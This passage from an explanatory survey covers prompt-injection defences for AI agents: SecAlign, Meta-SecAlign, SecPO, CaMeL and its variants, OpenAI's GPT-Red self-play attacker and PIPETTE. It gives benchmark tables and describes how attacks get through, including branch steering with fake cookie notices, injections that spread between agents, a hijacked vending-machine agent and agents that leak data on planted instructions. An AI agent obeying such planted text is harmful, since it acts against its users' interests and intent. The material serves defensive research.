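The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was for the original model and the bad answer becomes less likely. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training multiplies the probability of the recipe by e^10 and divides that of the yoga answer by e^30, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (10 + 30) = 4 and the loss drops to about 0.02. A factor of e^30 is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a 100-token answer, making each token about a quarter less likely produces that factor.

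A program builds SecAlign's training examples by taking two requests from an existing collection and planting one in the other's document, so nobody has to write or label the examples. In tests on a Llama 3 8B model trained this way, the handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the strongest optimised attack succeeded 8% of the time.

### Keeping the model useful

The original tests covered mostly short text tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email, a calendar, a bank account and a travel booking service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases (949 in current versions), in which a tool returns text with a planted instruction. It measures both how many tasks the agent completes and how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

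Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and found that the share of AgentDojo's agent tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Every planted instruction in the training data came at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request.

Meta-SecAlign places about half of the planted instructions at the start of the document instead. It also uses the original model's answers as training targets, so the model doesn't have to learn another model's style at the same time. The table compares the three versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

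| Test | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web navigation tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Difficult knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 67.7% | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, other tool use (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, text tasks (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
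| Attack success, text tasks with optimised attacks (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The large gain on AgentDojo is specific to this Llama model, which before the training often failed to call a tool or repeated the same calls in a loop. On Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign lowered the share of completed tasks from 89.7% to 87.6%. The training therefore seems to reduce usefulness only slightly.

The success rates of fixed attacks are low, but they depend on how a developer applies the method and when the planted instructions take effect. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SecAlign as a comparison for their own defence, fixed attacks still succeeded 21% to 57% of the time on three benchmarks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the 70B Meta-SecAlign model on planted instructions that take effect only when the user sends a later message. None worked immediately, but 11.8%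 worked at the later message. By then the planted text was part of the conversation history, and the new message came from the trusted user.

### Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack

Adaptive attackers removed most of the protection from Meta-SecAlign, which had appeared to improve security twelvefold in tests with fixed attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 65 cases against the original Qwen3.6-27B and in 63 against the Meta-SecAlign version.

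They attribute part of the failure to the comparison with the original model in SecAlign's loss. The comparison is meant to stop the model from changing more than necessary, but the original model readily obeys planted instructions. Suppose the original model gives the yoga answer a log-probability of −20 when the document contains the yoga question and −300 when it doesn't. If training lowers the −20 to −60, SecAlign's loss counts a drop of 40. With β = 0.1, the loss is then close to zero and further training barely changes the model, although the yoga answer is still far more likely than it would be without the attack.

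SecPO replaces π₀(*g*|*x*) and π₀(*b*|*x*) with the original model's probabilities for the same document *without* the planted instruction. In the example, the yoga answer's target is around −300, so the loss is still very high at −60. SecPO also puts more weight on examples where the planted instruction strongly changed the original model's preference. In one pair of training runs with identical data, SecAlign's loss reduced the average log-probability of bad answers to about −400, and SecPO's reduced it to about −700.

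The final model also trained on planted instructions that an automated attacker had strengthened. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, DTaP (harder fixed attacks on agents) | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

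On AgentDojo, all three versions had a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request. The new loss accounts for a good part of the improvement. When models were trained on the same stronger attacks, it cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with SecAlign's loss. SecPO is still new, and its main AgentDojo result comes from only 80 cases. The attack succeeded in seven of them.

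### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is designed on the assumption that a model may obey planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with an example from that paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

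A planning model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_recent_notes()
title    = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program:

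1. It fetches the notes and stores them under the name `notes`, without showing them to the planning model.
2. For each `extract` line, it passes the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
3. It attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Because `address` comes from the notes, it inherits their tags.
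4. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy might let the assistant send a document only to people who already have access to it.
5. If the policy forbids the step, the interpreter stops it or asks the user for approval.

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and adds an instruction to send every file on the drive to an outside address. Even if the instruction fully controls the quarantined model's output, that model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that sends every file. The order of steps was fixed before any model read the notes, which security engineers call control-flow integrity.

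The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the wrong person. Willison had proposed the split between a planning model and a quarantined one in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that his design allowed this attack. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to stop it.

An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. If the notes list the wrong address for Bob, a model with SecAlign training has no instruction to ignore and will correctly report what the notes say. CaMeL's policy can still stop the email because it checks where the address came from. The same rule delays honest requests, since Bob's real address comes from the same notes. Unless the policy recognises the address, the user has to approve the message, and people who see many approval requests tend to accept them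 without reading. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which makes Willison nervous even after two decades in application security.

### Security and usefulness in tests

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests mostly support the claim about security but show that CaMeL makes agents much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and ran the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *CapLite* (2026), which covered 15 models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used 93,700 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Both papers present competing defences, so their developers had little reason to tune CaMeL well.

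Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the loss depends on the model. On a benchmark of industrial multi-agent tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the format in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt.

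A better planning model does not help CaMeL when a task's steps depend on untrusted text. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, consists of tasks in which the data should change what the agent does next. In *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks under attack. An undefended agent completed 35.4% of tasks under attack, and 51.1% of the attacks on it succeeded. Meta-SecAlign does not have this limitation. On Qwen3.6-27B, it completed 76.7% of harmless AgentDyn tasks, and 4.8% of fixed attacks succeeded.

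*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) included both defences in a small comparison. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time both with no defence and against the 70B SecAlign model, and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL. However, CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses another language model to find and remove planted text, completed 90% and let through 7.5% of attacks. The SecAlign model is derived from an older Llama model, so its result does not isolate the effect of SecAlign's training. None of the benchmark's original attacks succeeded against any configuration, so testing with those alone would have hidden these differences.

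*INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, found that a CaMeL-style control on an agent's command line did not measurably reduce attack success, whereas a defence trained into the model did. This finding applies only to that adaptation, not to CaMeL in general. But it shows that CaMeL's guarantee depends on the complete design, and that a developer who borrows only parts of it may get no benefit.

### Attacks that CaMeL does not cover

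CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. All three ran CaMeL, without additional policies. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent contained the summary, including the planted instruction. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that sent the email.

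Multi-CaMeL gives each request between agents two fields. One holds instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The other holds values that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. On an AgentDojo variant with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but this reflects the age of the attacks more than the model's robustness, since adaptive testing elsewhere has broken every leading model.

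Programs with branches create another weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planning model cannot see the screen, so its plan needs branches for every likely situation, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

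An attacker cannot add a branch to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake notice and went to the attacker's website. Policies offer little protection because, unlike "send this file to this person", "click at this position" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

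*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the damage by assigning each branch its permitted websites and tools before the agent starts. If only untrusted content could determine which branch to take, the system asks the user.

Other gaps remain even with a single agent and a simple plan. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL depends on a trustworthy request and correct policies. It also lists side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the number of times an agent visits a page. Permitted steps can also combine to produce a forbidden result. A policy might allow the assistant to copy a salary list into a team folder and, separately, to share that folder with a contractor, who could then read the salaries.

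Much of the follow-up work tries to make the design more efficient or easier to use. CapLite, which is meant for small models, does without security rules written by the model. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, and no attack succeeded. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and have the planning model repair it. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, after using time and tokens on the earlier steps.

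It is unclear whether any company uses CaMeL in a large product. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses what businesses would need to use it, including a purpose-built language to replace Python, which is so flexible that it is hard to prove where information can flow.

### Whether prompt injection can be fully removed

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never be fully stopped. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, so using training, markers and detectors to impose one can make attacks harder but cannot rule them out.

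He therefore suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Like Vassilev and colleagues, he wants developers to plan for successful attacks. He adds that the safeguards limiting the damage should not themselves be language models. He also wants developers to watch for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker refining an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

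SecAlign's record fits this argument. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign each looked strong until researchers tried better attacks, and SecPO still failed in seven of 80 cases. However, the argument includes no minimum success rate, and the drop from 63 cases to seven helps anyone whose attackers have limited time. Whether it is enough depends on the stakes. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

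CaMeL is a harder test for the comparison with SQL injection, because it restores much of what a parameterised query provides. The planning model receives only trusted text, and multi-CaMeL has separate fields for instructions and data. Rewording an injection 800 times doesn't help an attacker make the agent take a step outside the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the injection. CaMeL is consistent with David C's claim that injection cannot be fully removed, because that claim is about the model, and CaMeL's quarantined model is still as easy to fool as any other. He recommends designs of this kind and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first.

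The comparison with SQL injection fails because people want an assistant to read an email and act on it. A website never needs to run a database command that a visitor has typed into a form, so it loses no functionality by separating commands from data. CaMeL can prevent an email's text from determining the assistant's next step, but it completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where such text is supposed to determine the next step.

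For such tasks, David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. This rule would have stopped the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because an assistant reading an outsider's email could not have opened internal documents. But the assistant also could not have answered an employee's question that required both the email and the documents.

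## GPT-Red and training against an automated attacker

SecPO's final model trained partly on planted instructions that an automated attacker had strengthened. OpenAI does something similar for its commercial models on a far larger scale, training one language model to write attacks and the others to withstand them. The objective is still the min-max one used for image classifiers, but a language model rather than PGD searches for the worst case.

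### Hardening the Atlas browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model views pages, clicks and types for the user. The agent may therefore read text from anyone who can send the user an email, share a document or publish a web page. In December 2025, OpenAI updated it after an internal automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker searches:

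1. The attacker, a language model, drafts an injection that is meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending money.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across this text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.

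OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts by adjusting the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. This method suits the problem because it can use delayed results, and whether an injection worked is often clear only at the end of a harmful task that may take the agent dozens of steps. Some of the resulting attacks used strategies absent from OpenAI's human red-teaming and from outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

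OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which customers cannot. This improves OpenAI's chances of finding a weakness before outsiders do.

OpenAI then retrained the agent, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the model's safety instructions. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped.

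OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to give it narrow instructions. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the admission raised the question of whether agents can ever work safely across the open web.

### Self-play

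In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker trained by self-play. In this form of reinforcement learning, GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models train against each other at the same time.

Each training scenario gives the defender a task and specifies what GPT-Red can control and what counts as a successful attack. For example, GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful injection. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

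Without the second condition, a defender could succeed by refusing to open any email, which would make it useless for summarising an inbox. OpenAI does not give a formula for its rewards. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, who studied similar training on open-weight models, use

*r* = *U* · (1 − *A*).

*U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. Each is 0 otherwise. The agent therefore earns a reward only when it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

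As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. This training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which turn a pre-trained model into a finished product. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write injections to train GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors had done the same for each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers do not get its attacking skills.

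### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on an internal copy of an indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2025. Both wrote attacks against GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so the result does not show which was more efficient. GPT-5.1 was also several versions old by then.

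A second test targeted a real AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result. The test shows that an attacker can practise on a simulation and then succeed against the real system, although it involved only one agent.

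In a third test, GPT-Red tried to get a coding agent to leak confidential data in ten new scenarios. It succeeded in more of them, and used fewer tokens, than a GPT-5.5 model that OpenAI had prompted to act as an attacker. This suggests that GPT-Red's attack training gave it skill beyond the general ability of a strong model.

OpenAI's red team has also found injections that spread, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which cites the security company Adversa AI. In simulations, hijacked agents copied the injection into email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it.

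### What OpenAI means by "direct" and "indirect"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to get around constraints in higher-priority messages, such as the developer's. For example, a student might try to get complete answers from a homework tutor that the developer has told to give only hints. Direct injections test the instruction hierarchy. An "indirect" injection comes from a third party through a tool and tries to make the agent do something outside the user's request. Only the indirect scores measure prompt injection in the sense used here.

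The best-known figures are for direct attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark, it had one sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI also checked general abilities and unnecessary refusals. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures.

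TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on the same model succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as direct attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the 3.77% figure and reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct and 99.79% of indirect attempts. Cross gives the corresponding rates for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% and 97.13%, taking the second from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The table gives the indirect results as attack success rates per attempt.

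| Model | Indirect attempts that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | Cross |

If Cross's figures are right, most of the improvement was in Astra. Attacks succeeded about 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than the previous Luna, assuming OpenAI had not made the test harder. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so the September figures no longer describe its newest model.

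### When the training attacker also sets the test

OpenAI trains these models on GPT-Red's attacks and also uses GPT-Red's attacks as the main test of the result. The test uses new scenarios, so good results show that the models have not simply memorised the training scenarios. But because the attacker is the same, a low attack success rate may only mean that the model has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks had the same problem.

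An average can also hide a weakness to one technique. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack, using fake reasoning, that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that the attack's success rate is below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could still be far above the 0.05% average for direct attacks.

Tests with other attackers are therefore more informative. The security company Gray Swan evaluated GPT-6 Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks from its own red-teaming competitions. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a 3.5-fold improvement. The improvement on OpenAI's own indirect test was 18-fold.

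Astra therefore also improved against attacks other than GPT-Red's, though OpenAI's test probably overstates the improvement. But the attacks in Gray Swan's test came from competitions held by April 2026, before either model's release, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra. Astra also ran with its safeguards enabled, so the improvement may not come from training alone.

Another experiment in the GPT-6 Astra system card shows how resistance can fail in an unfamiliar setting. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment that had a simulated message board but no internet access. Posts urged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, although OpenAI had trained it against GPT-Red. OpenAI classes this as communication between agents, but it meets the usual definition of prompt injection. The designers had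 repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke the behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. GPT-6 Astra never followed the instructions.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI separates training from testing more. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that produced no training data, and the attackers in its longer adaptive tests differ from those used in training. OpenAI does not describe a similar split for its internal prompt injection tests.

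Completely independent evidence on the newest models is scarce. AI Now, a research institute, found that popular agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to prompt injection. When a user asked an agent to check third-party material for security problems, planted text could make it run malicious code on the user's system. Such attacks therefore remain possible in practice, but the finding does not provide a success rate that can be compared with OpenAI's.

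OpenAI's internal rates are also per attempt, so they understate the threat from a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against an Anthropic model from February 2026 without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker can also reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page with an injection that works 0.21% of the time, about 21 of them will follow it.

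### More attacks, no better defence

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection gives better protection, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. They ran the tools against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks.

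The researchers collected every injection that worked and retrained the target on them. They retrained each of the two models in two ways, by fine-tuning on recorded correct actions and by reinforcement learning, which made four setups. They then tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. One used fixed injections, and the other two rewrote theirs for up to about 250 attempts per task. The main result is the worst-case rate, the highest of the three attack success rates.

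PISmith was the better attacker against Qwen3-4B, succeeding on 68.75% of the practice tasks and collecting 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. But Qwen's worst-case rate was higher after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks (47.5%, or 19 of the 40 tasks) than after training on RL-Hammer's (27.5%, or 11 tasks).

PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defence on Llama with both training methods, though only by one or two tasks. In the fourth setup, it gave the stronger defence by one task. Even the gap of eight tasks could be chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two collections were equally useful. Having two thirds more attacks did not make Qwen clearly safer, but the experiment does not prove that more attacks make a defence worse.

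Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks on them had already worked against the undefended Qwen. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots rather than to typical use.

### Why variety matters

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Suppose an agent is vulnerable to ten techniques. Training on 5,000 rewordings of one technique might teach it to resist only that one, while training on 500 attacks spread across eight techniques might leave it vulnerable to only two. An attacker with 250 attempts can try all ten and needs only one to work.

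The training method encourages repetition. Both tools write a group of injections for each task and score each one as

*a* = (*r* − μ)/σ,

where *r* is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, μ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. If two injections out of eight work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes score 1.7 and the failures score −0.6. Training then makes injections like the two successes more likely. If both relied on telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, the next group will contain more of the same. The target does not change while the tool trains, so the trick keeps working.

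Both tools are designed to encourage varied attacks, but they measure variety by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which also covers automated attacks on agents, notes that most earlier injection attackers aimed to succeed with few queries and did not treat variety as an explicit goal. Google's system for testing Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published how many it covers.

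The finding by He and colleagues does not apply directly to GPT-Red because the defenders it attacks learn during training, so an overused trick eventually stops earning rewards. OpenAI says this forces GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but it has not published a measure of their diversity either.

### PIPETTE's reward for new techniques

PIPETTE keeps the target fixed and instead stops paying the full reward for techniques that the attacker has already used. After each successful injection, a language model writes a short explanation of how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program converts each explanation into a list of numbers and looks for a small set of techniques that can be combined to reproduce them all. It does this by minimising

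½ · ‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α · ‖Γ‖₁.

- *X* contains the explanations, one per column.
- *D* is the dictionary of techniques, also one per column.
- Γ records how much of each technique goes into each explanation.
- The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the explanations.
- The second is the sum of the absolute values in Γ, multiplied by a constant α. It favours explanations that use only a few techniques.

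For each new attack, the program picks out the most relevant techniques in the dictionary. Another language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack, and the program rescales this to a score *E* between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

*r*(new) = *A* · (1 − *E*),

where *A* is again 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a rating of 5 earns nothing extra because the dictionary already explains it fully. A rating of 2 gives *E* = 0.25 and an extra reward of 0.75. Nonsense earns nothing, however new it is, because it does not work. The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals and keeps the old techniques, so the attacker cannot profit by returning to them later.

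Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case hijacking rate in all four setups. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
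| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so variety is not the only difference. But on Qwen it collected only 16% more than PISmith. The extra attacks are unlikely to explain the drop from 19 tasks to 8, since PISmith had collected more attacks than RL-Hammer with no clear benefit.

The researchers also measured how well each collection explained unfamiliar attacks, on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen, RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE reached about 0.60. The researchers have not checked the ratings against human judgement, and they do not claim that low variety is the only cause of weak defences.

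The fine-tuned models look safest in the table but are also less useful. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, and fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks reduced it to 29.9%. An agent that attempts less gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so some of the apparent security may come from reduced ability.

### Checking each action

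PIPETTE's own training method is meant to avoid this loss. Before acting, the agent reasons through two checks. It first looks in the latest tool output for instructions or other attempts to redirect it. It then checks whether every planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Under the second check, the agent can use an address from an email to send a message the user asked for, but it cannot send a new message on the email's instructions alone.

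The overall reward, *r* = *U* · (1 − *A*), gives little guidance about where an agent went wrong. An agent that ignores an injection but stops halfway through the user's task gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE therefore adds a reward for every token. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection, so a program can calculate how likely the model would be to write each token under two different hints:

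*r*(token) = ln[ π(token | ignore the injection) / π(token | obey the injection) ].

Suppose a token that begins a bank transfer has a probability of 1% with the first hint and 60% with the second. The reward is ln(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1, so training makes that token less likely. A token that continues the user's task might have probabilities of 50% and 5%, for a reward of about 2.3. The program limits the size of these rewards and adds them to the overall reward. The finished agent receives no hints.

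He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the results under a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting.

| Training | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Overall reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
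| With checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on varied attacks provided most of the protection against this attack. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work while under attack. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any tool output it considers suspicious, let through even fewer of these attacks (0.2%), but the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks with it.

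The checks add little computation. Across four groups of tasks, token use changed by −28% to +16%, and the time per task changed by less than a second.

### PIPETTE under repeated attack

The hardest test used the two attacks that rewrite their injections after seeing how the agent responds. TAP is a search that follows the most promising branches, while genetic search evolves a varied population of injections. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks that each attack hijacked within about 250 attempts, first for TAP and then for genetic search.

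| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD (another trained defence) | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

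GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that already had instruction-hierarchy training, so its results are an independent test of that method. Genetic search hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks, although a language model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections. PIPETTE reduced the number of hijacked tasks to four. These results are weak evidence about OpenAI's current commercial models, which have trained against GPT-Red.

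PIPETTE only slightly reduced the share of tasks Qwen3.6-27B completed without an attack, from 93.8% before training to 92.8% after. Under repeated attack, completion fell further, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

These results probably overestimate how well PIPETTE would withstand a determined attacker. The attacking model was small, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, so it could learn about the defence only from the agent's behaviour. An attacker who knew about the two checks could try to make a harmful action look authorised. Nobody has yet published a test of PIPETTE against an attacker as strong as GPT-Red.

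He and colleagues also ran only one round of attack and retraining, so their results cannot show whether retraining created new weaknesses. They suspect a second round would be hard to start because the attacker would have too few successes to learn from. In OpenAI's self-play, the attacker and the defenders improve together, so the attacker is less likely to face a defender it can never beat.

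## Open-weight models trained without dangerous knowledge

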